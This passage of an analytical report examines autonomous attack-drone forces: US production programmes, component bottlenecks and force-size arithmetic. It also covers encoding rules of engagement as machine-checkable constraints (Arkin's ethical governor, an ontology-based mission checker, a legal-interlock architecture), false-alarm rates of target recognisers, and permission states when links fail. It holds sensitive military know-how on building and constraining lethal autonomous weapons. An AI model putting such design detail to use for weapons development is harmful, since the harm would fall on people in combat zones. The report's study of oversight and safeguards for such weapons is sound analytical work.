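| Yelabuga, Shahed drones | About 165 (2025) | Five new halls, no figure |
| Drone Dominance, small drones | About 80 (March to August 2026) | About 465 under the original plan |

### Replicator and its successors

The Pentagon has missed a target of this kind before. In August 2023 it launched Replicator, an initiative to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Officials suggested that hundreds had arrived by the deadline, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number is classified. Current and former officials told The Washington Times (2025) that disputes over authority within the Pentagon had sometimes slowed the work.

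The Pentagon then moved everything in Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within Special Operations Command. In June 2026 it placed that group under a single manager for nearly all uncrewed systems. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the department aims to establish by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the new command. A separate programme, Drone Dominance, buys the small attack drones and has taken over much of Replicator's original aim.

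One former official concluded from Replicator that established defence companies often can't expand production quickly, while venture-backed firms can. The first round of Drone Dominance only partly supports this. One young company, Neros, delivered its full order of 2,400 drones and won another for 2,000. But by late August 2026, more than five months after the contest, only three of the 11 companies had finished, although the schedule allowed them four and a half months. Roblin counted 13,440 drones delivered out of 22,320 ordered from all suppliers. The invented force's factory would build 13,440 in two weeks. Despite the delays, Hegseth spoke in October of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and asked for roughly $50 billion more.

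### The inputs that limit output

Roblin thinks a shortage of parts, including motors, batteries, chips, sensors and motor speed controllers, probably caused the American delays. US law bars the military from using the cheap Chinese components that Russian and Ukrainian makers rely on. Most of the late companies had delivered about half their orders, so they evidently knew how to build the drones, though inexperience could also explain some of the delay. The programme's designers expected the shortage and hoped that large orders would persuade American suppliers to expand.

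Small, powerful electric motors usually contain magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and China makes most of the world's supply, so a country can open a motor factory and still depend on foreign magnets. Ordinary chips can handle a drone's flight control, but a target recogniser that runs on the drone needs a more powerful computer, like the Nvidia boards in the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia.

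Production of explosives and propellants, which the industry calls energetic materials, is harder to expand than production of electronics. Few civilian factories can switch to making them, and a new plant needs land, safety permits and trained staff. The United States closed its last TNT plant in 1986 and ordered a new one only in 2024. Fuzes contain little material, but a new supplier has to show that its fuzes are safe to handle and reliable before an army will use them.

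The part in shortest supply relative to need limits the output of the whole factory. If each of the hypothetical drones had four motors, the factory would need 4,000 motors a day, along with 1,000 each of batteries, warheads and fuzes. If only 2,000 motors arrived, it could build only 500 drones, however many robots it had, and the extra warheads would pile up.

### Output, losses and the size of the force

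Once production and losses have settled down, a simple formula gives the number of drones in the force:

force size = production rate × average life

For the invented force, that is 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 drones, including those on trucks and in storage. If delivery takes three days, about 3,000 of the 10,000 are on their way to the front.

If better air defences double each drone's daily risk of loss from 10% to 20%, the average life falls to five days. With 1,000 drones built a day, the force gradually shrinks from 10,000 towards 1,000 × 5 = 5,000. Staying at 10,000 would require building 2,000 a day. On the first day the force loses 2,000 drones and gains 1,000, leaving 9,000. On the second it loses 1,800 and gains 1,000, leaving 8,200. It has about 6,600 after five days and 5,500 after ten. A commander therefore has about a week to notice the trend, but a factory that is short of motors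 is unlikely to double its output in that time.

One-way drones destroy themselves when they strike, so their attacks count as losses too. If the commander used all 10,000 in one day and losses then returned to their original rate, the force would need about three weeks to recover to 9,000. The factory's output therefore limits how often she can launch large attacks, but not how large a single attack can be.

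### From battlefield data to the factory

In a fully closed loop, software would analyze the results of each day's attacks and change the weapon's design, and the factory would build the new version without anyone's approval. Some of these steps are automated, but people move the work from one step to the next.

Drone makers already learn quickly from combat. DroneXL (2026) reports that Fire Point has gone through seven generations of navigation in three years, or about one every five months, and attributes the pace to Russian jamming. Suppliers in Drone Dominance revise their drones with frontline testing units in weekly or monthly cycles, according to testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). In the programme's first contest, only 24% of the drones flew 10 kilometres. In the second, about half a year later, all 11 models in the long-distance trial reached 15 kilometres. Some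 of that improvement may come from a different set of entrants, but the results suggest that human engineers with good feedback can improve drones quickly.

Software is the easiest part of a weapon to update automatically from combat data. A computer can retrain a target recogniser on new images and send the file to the factory, which installs it on every drone it builds. Hardware changes take longer because someone has to find a supplier for the new part, sign a contract and rearrange the production line. At Arsenal-1, even a new version of the cart that holds the aircraft during assembly took about eight weeks. No known factory redesigns a weapon from combat data and builds it without human approval.

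Skipping the approval would save some time. For each day that engineers spend reviewing an update, the hypothetical factory builds another 1,000 drones with the old software. But if a bad update goes unnoticed, the factory builds 1,000 drones a day that are worse than the old ones in ways nobody has measured, whereas the commander knows roughly how often the old version is wrong.

The loop could also train the software on wrong or incomplete data. Suppose a drone labels an ambulance as a troop carrier and destroys it. If the software counts this as a successful attack and trains the next recogniser on the image, the new version will make the same mistake with higher confidence. A person who looked at the image could correct the label. Drones that crash or lose their link send back little or no data, so the software would also learn little from these failures, which are the most important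 ones to fix.

Under American policy, a person still decides when an unmanned system is ready for mass production. *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum from the Department of War (the administration's secondary name for the Department of Defense), gives that decision to the new manager, who can also halt the fielding of any system. The memorandum leaves open whether a software update to a drone already in production needs a fresh decision. In a force that replaces all its drones about every ten days, such updates could change the drones' behaviour more often than new models would.

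## Turning rules of engagement into checks a machine can run

A drone leaves the invented force's factory with general software, but its constraint monitor also needs the rules for its particular mission in a form it can check. Armies write rules of engagement in ordinary language for people to interpret. Some are easy to turn into arithmetic, but others require judgement that nobody has managed to write down. Since the 2000s, researchers have built several systems that check a robot's proposed actions against encoded rules. The logic works in simulation, but another part of the weapon has to supply the facts about the target and its surroundings.

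### Which rules translate

The table sorts some typical rules, starting with the easiest to translate.

| Rule | What the machine compares | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only from 06:00 to 12:00 | The clock with the two times | Very little |
| Use only the approved warhead | The fitted warhead's type with the order | Very little |
| Attack only inside the box | The target's coordinates with the corners of the box | Position error |
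| Keep 500 metres from villages and no-strike sites | The target's distance from each place on a list | Position error, or a place missing from the list |
| Attack only armoured vehicles | The recogniser's label and score with a threshold | A wrong label |
| Spare anyone who surrenders | Posture and gestures with examples of surrender | Hidden or unfamiliar signs |
| Fire in self-defence only at hostile intent | Behaviour with a presumed purpose | The same behaviour fits several purposes |
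| Cause no excessive civilian harm | Expected harm with military advantage | The two have no common unit |

Rules about time, weapon type, area and listed sites translate directly into checks because the software only has to compare numbers or look up a name. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues add permission prerequisites, which stop a robot from taking a certain step until someone approves it. The rule about armoured vehicles looks as simple but is harder to check reliably, because its input is a neural network's statistical guess.

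Hostile intent is hard to check because it concerns what a person is about to do. A driver who speeds towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or taking a relative to hospital, and the same video could show either. Proportionality is harder still, because even with a perfect forecast that a strike on a tank would kill two civilians, software would need a value for destroying the tank to weigh against their deaths, and that value changes with the battle. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) summarises the targeting rules of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. Under these rules, an attack must have a specific military objective, which recognition software can help to identify, and must aim at a military advantage, which the software cannot judge.

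Weapons have used fixed rules for decades. The air-defence systems Aegis and Patriot use simple if-then code that lets engineers trace each output back to its inputs, according to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). Accidents have still happened, as in 2003, when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had classified as a missile. Code can apply a rule for missiles correctly and still kill an aircrew if the classification is wrong.

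American developers now convert some legal rules into safeguards such as geofencing, which confines a system to a set area, and mechanisms for aborting an attack. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026) gives two examples from the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, Anduril's Lattice and Shield AI's Hivemind. Both propose actions but do not authorise lethal force. Hivemind also has independent monitors that keep the AI within preset limits of safe operation, but an aircraft can stay within those limits and still attack the wrong target. *Compliance by Design II* (2026) argues that such monitors help lawyers reviewing a new weapon to predict how it will behave. It also warns that companies keep many of the algorithms secret, which limits how closely the government can examine them.

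### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and two colleagues demonstrated an "ethical governor" for armed robots, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out. Researchers generally credit it as the first implementation of ethical reasoning by a machine, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018).

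The governor takes in the proposed attack, the robot's sensor data, the mission details and any outside intelligence. The robot's perception system gives each possible target a class, such as combatant, and a measure of certainty. The governor turns all this into short statements, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility", and recalculates them every time the robot proposes an attack.

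The governor keeps its rules in two stores. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Each rule has a description for people and a logical form for the machine. The ban on attacking cultural property, for example, applies when two statements are both true:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

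If the robot has identified its target with enough certainty, the governor checks for violated prohibitions, and a single violation blocks the attack. If it finds none, it looks for an obligation to attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". Without one, the robot holds fire even though no rule forbids the attack. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that permission alone is not enough to justify lethal force. This default is cautious because the robot holds fire in situations nobody foresaw, but it gives less protection when the obligation is broad. For example, an obligation to engage every armoured vehicle in the box would cover anything the recogniser labelled as one.

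The governor next estimates the harm. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches for release points that would destroy the target without breaking a prohibition. Among those points, it picks the one with the least expected damage and fewest casualties. It then checks whether the expected civilian harm is within the limit for the target's military importance, which people have rated from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 allows no civilian harm, 2 allows low harm, 3 and 4 allow medium harm, and 5 allows high harm. If the harm is too great, the governor tries a less effective weapon. It either approves the strike with a particular weapon and release point, or blocks it and reports the reason to the planning software and the operator.

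The team demonstrated the governor in a simulator, with a drone whose default was to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside its kill zone, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor approved the attack after finding a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

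Both verdicts followed correctly from the rules. But the simulator supplied the facts, so the demonstration did not test whether a real camera could identify the soldiers or notice the taxi. The team had also made up the weapons' blast radii and the scale of acceptable harm. The governor allowed the bomb despite the taxi because people had rated the convoy 2, which permits low civilian harm. If they had rated it 1, the governor would have rejected the bomb and tried a smaller weapon. A rating of 5 permits even the highest category of harm.

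*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could do the reasoning needed to judge proportionality. The demonstration is consistent with that, because people judged proportionality when they drew up the scale and rated the convoy, and the software only looked up the answer.

To make this human responsibility explicit, Arkin and colleagues designed companion software that shows the operator every obligation to use lethal force, with a justification, and makes him accept each one by ticking a box. Responsibility also falls on the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them for the machine. Only a person may override a prohibition. The team kept neural networks out of the ethical components so that people could read every rule, and allowed no learned changes during a mission. Ticking boxes would be practical for the invented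 force, since a thousand drones can share one order. But the operator may accept a rule without foreseeing what it would permit five hours later.

### The Naval Postgraduate School's mission ontology

The governor checks each attack as the robot proposes it, whereas researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon check the whole mission plan before launch. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) treats a mission as a flow chart of goals. A robot can leave a goal when it succeeds, when it fails for good, or when it detects that continuing would break a constraint.

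The invented force's mission might have three goals: fly to the box, search it and attack a vehicle. If the target drives within 500 metres of a village during the attack, the constraint exit could send the drone back to the search. If the drone's engine fails, the failure exit ends the mission. Keeping these exits separate is useful because a drone stopped by a constraint still works and can look for another target.

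The team then translates the chart into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. It records which goals each vehicle can carry out and which constraints it can identify. Reasoning software can use these entries to prove that no path through the plan breaks a constraint. It can also verify that at least one path might achieve the goals, because a plan that forbade every attack would pass the first check. Planners can add a constraint that requires the robot to consult a human commander before using lethal force.

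Such a proof is only as reliable as the ontology's entries. If the ontology records that a drone can identify a surrendering crew, the proof does not test whether it can. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise an imminent breach. The ontology also leaves out the conditions that would indicate an imminent breach, so someone has to define them separately.

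Missing entries can also cause problems. The team's ontology language, OWL, treats a fact that nobody has entered as unknown rather than false, so a rule meant to restrict the plan can lead the software to infer the missing fact. For example, if a rule required every attack to involve a drone that can recognise surrender, and the planner had entered no such drone, the software might infer that one exists instead of reporting an error. The team is exploring a different tool to avoid this.

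The approach grew out of sea trials with two underwater robots, but the evidence for the ontology comes mostly from simulation. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, prepared for Raytheon, applies the method to four naval scenarios of increasing difficulty. A project summary by Brutzman describes field experiments as the next stage, with missions such as finding a sailor overboard and escorting refugees in a lifeboat. Proving that the software on a real drone follows the approved plan is a separate task.

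### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture for AI agents of all kinds, from payment software to weapons. A military planner would write the mission plan as an ordinary operation order and attach programmable clauses to its paragraphs. Each clause would state a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and the notice it requires. An officer would then approve the plan with a cryptographic signature, and the system would record that officer as the person who set its limits.

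Before the weapon acts, a component called the legal interlock checks the act against the clauses. It can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a named person or forward it to a central system that has the necessary data. Machine learning may make a verdict stricter but cannot turn a denial into permission. For chosen classes of attack, the plan can require separate approval from the interlocks of a commander and a legal officer. These interlocks run under separate administration, so one compromised component could not authorise such an attack alone.

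Some clauses would run on a dedicated chip inside the weapon, where they apply with or without a radio link. The chip would enforce denials in hardware, and a commander's revocation of the mission's authority would trigger a hardware stop when it reached the weapon. The paper's fictional example is a rescue drone in the mountains, whose chip holds four clauses and blocks any manoeuvre that breaks them. Two more clauses run on the central system, which applies them to the drone's records once the link returns. While the drone is out of contact, its authority ends at limits the plan set in advance.

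Under this architecture, a drafter can leave a vague legal standard uncoded and pair it with a precise clause that means something different. In the paper's example, an AI agent that buys cinema tickets has a duty to act "as a good agent", and the paired clause requires it to call home for instructions five times a day and buy nothing if nobody answers. The invented force could likewise keep the sentence "cause no excessive civilian harm" and pair it with the ban on attacks within 500 metres of a village. The interlock would enforce the 500-metre limit, and an inquiry could still judge an attack by the vague standard.

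A drone could obey the distance rule and still cause excessive harm, for instance by striking a tank on a road full of refugees 600 metres from the village. The architecture therefore lets the drafter name an evaluator, either a person or an AI model, to check the act against the original sentence as well. But a person may be out of reach or have only seconds to check, and a model would have to make the kind of judgement that the precise clause was written to avoid.

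There is no published test of the full architecture yet. Simulations comparing it with existing controls are under way, and a paper on lethal weapons is still to come. Blycha and colleagues describe their claims about preventing failures as design claims, which still need a formal specification and a full account of possible attacks. The nearest measured evidence they cite comes from the Flinders Harness, a layer of fixed rules around AI models that give advice in the public sector. It improved all four models tested, across about 12,600 scored answers. This suggests that rules outside a model can improve its behaviour, but the harness's developers limit their recommendations to single answers and exclude highly autonomous uses.

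Civilian researchers are working on similar enforcers. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes separate software that enforces formally specified social, legal and ethical rules on an autonomous system while the system runs. It also provides its scenario and rules as a benchmark. The military designs have each used their own scenarios, so a shared benchmark would make them much easier to compare.

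### Running the example order through three cases

The invented force's order becomes a single logical condition when a planner joins the separate checks. The monitor allows an attack only if every line is true:

```
target is inside the box
AND time is between 06:00 and 12:00
AND label is "armoured vehicle" AND score is at least 0.95
AND (nearest village is more than 500 m away
     OR the brigade commander has agreed)
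AND nearest listed medical site is more than 500 m away
AND crew is not surrendering
```

A careful planner would subtract the possible position error from each distance before comparing it with the minimum allowed. Otherwise, a drone with a 300-metre error could strike too close to a village and still be logged as compliant.

The table shows three tanks, all inside the box at nine in the morning and well away from any village.

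| Check | Tank firing in open country | Tank parked near a clinic | Tank with its crew outside, hands raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, time and villages | True | True | True |
| Armoured vehicle, score at least 0.95 | True | True | True |
| More than 500 m from listed medical sites | True | False (150 m) | True |
| Crew not surrendering | True | Not needed | Unknown |
| Verdict | Allow | Forbid | Depends on how the monitor treats "unknown" |

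The tank in open country is the case that the order's authors had in mind, and the checks handle it well.

Near the clinic, a fixed distance replaces a judgement about proportionality. This rule is sometimes stricter than the law. An attack with a small warhead on a tank 450 metres away might well be lawful, but the monitor would block it, and the commander would have to use a weapon under direct human control. The rule can also be too lax. A field clinic that medics set up in a tent this morning would not be on the drone's list, so the monitor would allow an attack 50 metres from it.

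The recogniser correctly identifies the surrendering crew's vehicle as a tank. But if the drone has no way to detect surrender, and the monitor treats "no surrender detected" as "not surrendering", it will allow an attack that kills people whom the law protects, even though the program works as written. The choice of how to treat a missing detection is easy to overlook in the code. Arkin's governor has a step for surrender, in which it holds fire and notifies friendly forces to take prisoners, but this also relies on the robot to recognise the surrender.

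The safer choice is to forbid the attack whenever an answer is unknown, or to refer the decision to a person if one is available. The drone would then need positive evidence that the crew is still fighting. A planner could require, for example, that the vehicle has moved or fired within the last minute. This would protect most crews who had climbed out and rule out inflatable decoys, but it would also spare every parked tank, the easiest kind to hit.

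### Why a confident recogniser is not enough

In all three cases the label was correct. In the earlier example, with 20 armoured vehicles among 400 others, about three in ten of the recogniser's reports were wrong, and targets can be much rarer than that. Suppose that drones see 10,000 vehicles and one in 100 is a target. The recogniser detects 95% of targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else. It flags 95 of the 100 targets, but it also flags 99 of the 9,900 other vehicles. Only 95 of the 194 flagged vehicles are targets:

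(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 49%

The same recogniser would do very well in many laboratory tests. If half the vehicles in the test pictures were targets, 99% of the vehicles it flagged would be targets. A network trained on such a mixture may also give high scores that are accurate only for that mixture. The threshold of 0.95 in the example order therefore does not guarantee that 95% of the vehicles it lets through are targets.

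Better software would help, but for 95% of flagged vehicles to be targets, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 2,000 without the software missing more targets. The drone could also look twice. If the errors in the two looks were independent, about 99% of the vehicles flagged both times would be targets. But an ambulance built on an armoured hull looks much the same a second later, so the same error is likely to recur. If half the false alarms recurred on the second look, only about 65% of the vehicles flagged both times would be targets.

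The commander can often do more by choosing where to send the drones. On a stretch of front that civilians have left, where half the vehicles are targets, about 99% of the vehicles the original recogniser flags are targets. Someone with recent knowledge of the traffic has to estimate what share of the vehicles there are targets, and that estimate stops holding if refugees start using the road.

### The case against reducing law to rules

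In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2022), who teaches at West Point, argues that following the law takes far more than checking a list of conditions. Laws range from precise instructions to broad principles, and they often depend on vague words. Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, and how much that demands depends almost entirely on the meaning of "reasonable". Laws also affect one another's meaning. Lawyers have generally read the 1907 Hague Regulations' ban on killing enemies "treacherously" as a ban on assassination, which a programmer who had only the text would be unlikely to guess.

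*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) makes a more formal argument, using variants of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to save from a runaway tram, to construct situations in which a machine provably cannot meet the standards set for it. This counts against any promise that a robot will always obey the laws of war. The paper does not show how often a drone hunting tanks would face such a situation, or whether a soldier would do better.

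One reply is that a weapon only has to behave lawfully, whether or not it represents the law internally, so a network could learn from examples of lawful attacks. Schieman has some sympathy but objects that the network would at best learn something close to the ban on targeting civilians, and nobody could confirm that it had learned the ban itself. His objection is a good reason to keep explicit rules in a separate monitor.

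A more modest reply is that machines should apply only the part of the law that reduces to rules. The monitor would enforce limits on place, time and distance, and people would apply the rest. Blycha and colleagues take this position, leaving judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. This answers much of Schieman's objection, because a ban on attacks within 500 metres of a village can prevent some disproportionate attacks without capturing the meaning of "proportionate".

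But someone still has to make the remaining judgements. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and singling out the particular person or object. He argues that nobody can complete this duty when activating the weapon, because it applies to the actual target, which no one has identified yet. On this view, the invented force's commander has not finished verifying her targets when she launches the drones.

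States disagree about whether machines can lawfully make every evaluation an attack requires. In a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) describe two legal readings. On the first, only the effects of an attack matter, so any combination of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. On the second, the law also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves. Strict enough rules and a good enough recogniser could make the force lawful under the first reading, but better software alone could not do so under the second.

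The modest reply works best where little judgement is needed after launch, as with tanks on a front that civilians have left. The invented force's box contains villages and a clinic, and its order runs for six hours, so much judgement is still needed and nobody can exercise it. The commander could reduce the problem without changing the software by drawing a smaller box or approving one hour at a time.

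## Permissions when the link to the commander is lost or overloaded

Having a person approve every strike is one way to supply the judgement that software lacks. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey of the American Society for AI writes that this requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. The designers of a force like the invented one therefore have to decide before launch what a drone may do when nobody answers it. They also have to work out how many requests the operators can properly judge when the link is working.

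### Link, time and attention in Ukraine

Drones are most concentrated in the kill zone, a belt on both sides of the front where anything that moves is in danger. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) put the zone's edge at 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line in May. A Ukrainian corps commander said it reached 20 to 25 kilometres on each side in his sector and expected it to reach 30 by the end of the year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* (2026). If the invented force's box began at the front and extended 20 kilometres into enemy territory, most or all of it would lie inside such a zone.

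Jamming routinely cuts the operator's link there, and the link is especially fragile at the end of the flight. The War Zone observed that video from first-person-view drones often breaks up or cuts out just before impact. As a drone dives, hills and trees block its radio signal. RBC-Ukraine describes a Ukrainian guidance module, the TFL-1, that steers the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres in case the link fails. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone flies 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the link fails at that point, the operator cannot call off an attack on a tank, even if a bus pulls up beside it.

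If contact breaks before the operator has locked the software onto a target, the attack may never begin, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*. That risk gives drone makers a reason to let the software take over earlier.

Optical fibre avoids jamming because commands travel through a cable that the drone unspools behind it. But a Ukrainian developer told the Kyiv Independent that fibre reached about 20 kilometres, compared with about 30 for radio, so it would not reach the far edge of a 25-kilometre zone. Longer spools may help, but the drone becomes useless if something cuts the cable.

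A link can also fail without jamming. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, disrupted Ukrainian helicopter crews and jet interceptors that were hunting Russian drones. After three days, every mission that relied on the service had reportedly failed (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). Software on a drone usually cannot determine whether an enemy, a hill or a supplier has cut the link, so the rules for losing contact have to work for all three.

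Even when the link survives, operators can be overloaded. According to Carey, they report more engagements than they can meaningfully review, and Ukraine plans to have fewer operators supervise more aircraft. He accepts that approving each strike still works over fibre-optic cable or where nobody is jamming, but argues that it cannot be the main safeguard because it fails in the conditions where armies most want autonomous weapons.

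### The permission state

A drone's permission state is the set of actions its software may take at a given moment without new human input. Engineers can build it as a state machine, a fixed list of states with rules for moving between them. The drone is always in exactly one state. The hypothetical drone might have four states.

| State | What the drone may do | When the drone enters it |
|---|---|---|
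| Full permission | Search, track, and attack any target that passes the constraint monitor's checks | On reaching the box, if its position, camera and order are all good |
| Track only | Follow a target and report it, but not attack | Its position error exceeds 100 metres, its camera view is poor, or it has had no contact with headquarters for 30 minutes |
| Return | Fly to a designated area, relaying data on the way | After 15 minutes in track only, on recall, or when its battery runs low |
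| Make safe | Come down in an empty place with the warhead unable to detonate | Its order expires, or it cannot reach the designated area |

This design is easy to inspect because four states allow at most 12 moves between them, and a lawyer or test engineer can read the condition for each move before any drone takes off. The designers can also remove moves, and might, for example, give a drone no way out of "make safe".

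The numbers in the table are policy choices as much as technical ones. If the order required constant contact, a single jammer could stop every drone within its range from attacking, but with no contact requirement, the commander could not be sure of stopping the drones once she had released them. Under the 30-minute limit, a drone she can no longer reach will stop attacking within half an hour.

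The lower permission states also have drawbacks. Many cheap attack drones cannot land, so "return" may mean crashing in an uninhabited area. If one in ten of the invented force's drones crashed this way, soldiers would have to collect about 100 unexploded warheads a day.

### Permissions that come back too soon

Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli describes a loitering munition that regains its permissions too early. The munition is flying inside an area its commander has approved when its data link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys degrade its sensor picture. The software correctly moves to a state with fewer permissions. Then one signal improves, perhaps because a clean position update arrives or the link briefly returns. If the software restores permissions by simply reversing the steps that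 reduced them, that one improvement restores full permission while the other signals are still bad.

Suppose a drone is tracking a tank when smoke blows across the road and the satellite signal jumps, so the software limits the drone to tracking. Twenty seconds later, the drone's estimated position error falls to 80 metres, below the limit of 100, and the software restores full permission. But the recogniser has not had a clear view of the tank since before the smoke. If the constraint monitor reuses the label from that earlier view, it will allow an attack on whatever vehicle is now in the middle of the picture.

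A single limit also causes what Oktenli calls permission flapping. If the estimated error reads 90, 110, 95 and then 105 metres, the drone goes from full permission to track only, back to full permission and then to track only again. Engineers prevent this in other machines with hysteresis, the use of different limits for switching in each direction. For example, a thermostat may turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off only at 21.

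Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." When a required condition fails, the permission goes at once. To restore it, the software needs good evidence that lasts, confirmation from an independent source, fresh input from an operator, or some combination of these. The invented drone could lose full permission whenever its error passed 100 metres, and regain it only after three things had happened:

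- The estimated error had stayed below 50 metres for 60 seconds.
- The position from the camera had matched the position from the satellites.
- The recogniser had identified the target again from new images.

Requiring several clean readings in a row protects well against random noise. Suppose the drone takes one reading a second, and during jamming one reading in five looks clean by chance. A drone that needs only one clean reading gets its permission back after five seconds on average. If it needs ten in a row, the chance that any given ten readings all look clean is about one in ten million, assuming the errors are independent. That assumption fails for a deliberate false signal, which could look clean for as long as the enemy sent it, so the comparison with the camera matters more than the length of the wait.

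Oktenli would also tie each restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the navigation solution or the software version changes before the strike, the earlier authorisation should lapse. He wants waiting times to vary by weapon, because a gun defending a base against a mass attack may have to recover within seconds, while a loitering munition near civilians can wait. If the invented drone waits 60 seconds, a tank driving at 40 kilometres an hour travels about 670 metres, which is tolerable because the drone is following the tank anyway.

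One objection is that an enemy who knows the rule will jam constantly to protect its tanks. Oktenli replies that full permission on bad evidence does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission." He wants designers to plan a minimum set of useful functions for each weapon, so that a drone that may not attack can still navigate, keep tracking its target or relay data. A drone could also keep permission to attack some classes of target when several of its independent sensors agree.

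This reply is convincing for a drone that no longer knows where it is or can no longer see the target, because attacking would be close to guessing. It is less convincing when only the radio link is lost. The drone may still have a clear view of a tank in an empty field, and a rule that forbids the attack does give the enemy a refuge. Whether the drone should attack then depends mostly on who else might be in the field.

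### American policy on lost communications

The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons set a rule for lost links. If communications degraded or failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform was not allowed to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone could therefore finish attacking a tank that the operator had picked before the link dropped, but could not pick another target itself.

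Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, would probably have met this requirement. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens and that the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal.

The sentence on lost communications does not appear in the version now in force, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Its removal changes less in practice than it might seem, because even in 2012 the sentence was a condition for avoiding a review by senior officials, who could still approve a weapon that did not meet it. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the new text clearly requires review of a weapon with any autonomous mode, apart from a few exempt uses that are mostly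 defensive. A drone that began choosing its own targets when its link dropped would have such a mode, so it would generally need senior approval before development and again before fielding.

The hypothetical drones choose their own targets from the start, so the old sentence would not have covered them. They would come under the directive's broader rule on keeping to the intended time and area. Scharre notes that the limit on area was new in 2023. If a drone cannot keep to these limits while the link is down, it has to break off, because no operator can give it further input.

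Neither version of the directive requires a person to approve each strike. Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite such a requirement although it does not exist. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander could exercise that judgement before launch.

### Approval by mapped area

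Carey wants commanders to do that by making decisions for which they have time and information. For example, they can choose a weapon's "program", his term for the classes of target it may attack, the rules it applies and how independently it acts. Commanders of warships with the Aegis air-defence system already choose among such programs instead of approving every interception. But a drone may pass over a village, a friendly platoon and an empty field in one flight, and no single program suits all three. Jamming may also prevent the commander from changing the program mid-flight.

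He would therefore attach the programs to a map. The commander divides the battlefield into cells, rates the risk in each, and sets the most independence any weapon may have there during a fixed period. Each type of drone has a certified rating for how reliably it can run each program. In a cell without civilians or friendly troops, a drone with a suitable rating could attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and any other would need direct human control.

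The drone carries the map from launch, so it needs no message to change program when it crosses a line or its clock reaches a set time. When the period for a cell runs out, the drone switches to its most restrictive mode, much as an arming token can expire or an on-board legal clause can end the weapon's authority. Navigation errors grow when a drone loses its satellite signal, so Carey would also bar a drone from acting alone in any cell where its possible position error is too large.

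His legal argument starts from the commander's responsibility, which no machine can take over. He argues that this responsibility means something only if it attaches to a judgement the commander actually makes. Distinction and proportionality depend heavily on where civilians are and what a strike in a particular place would risk, and she can assess both in advance. Armies already control force this way with no-fire areas and kill boxes, marked areas that commanders open and close to attacks at set times. If a strike goes wrong, investigators can ask who rated the cell, what that person knew and whether the drone deserved its certificate.

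This argument is good for the part of the law that concerns places, but weaker for the part that concerns individual targets. A map can record that a field held no civilians at dawn, but not whether the armoured vehicle now crossing it is an ambulance. Sari's objection that nobody can finish verifying a target before identifying it therefore still applies.

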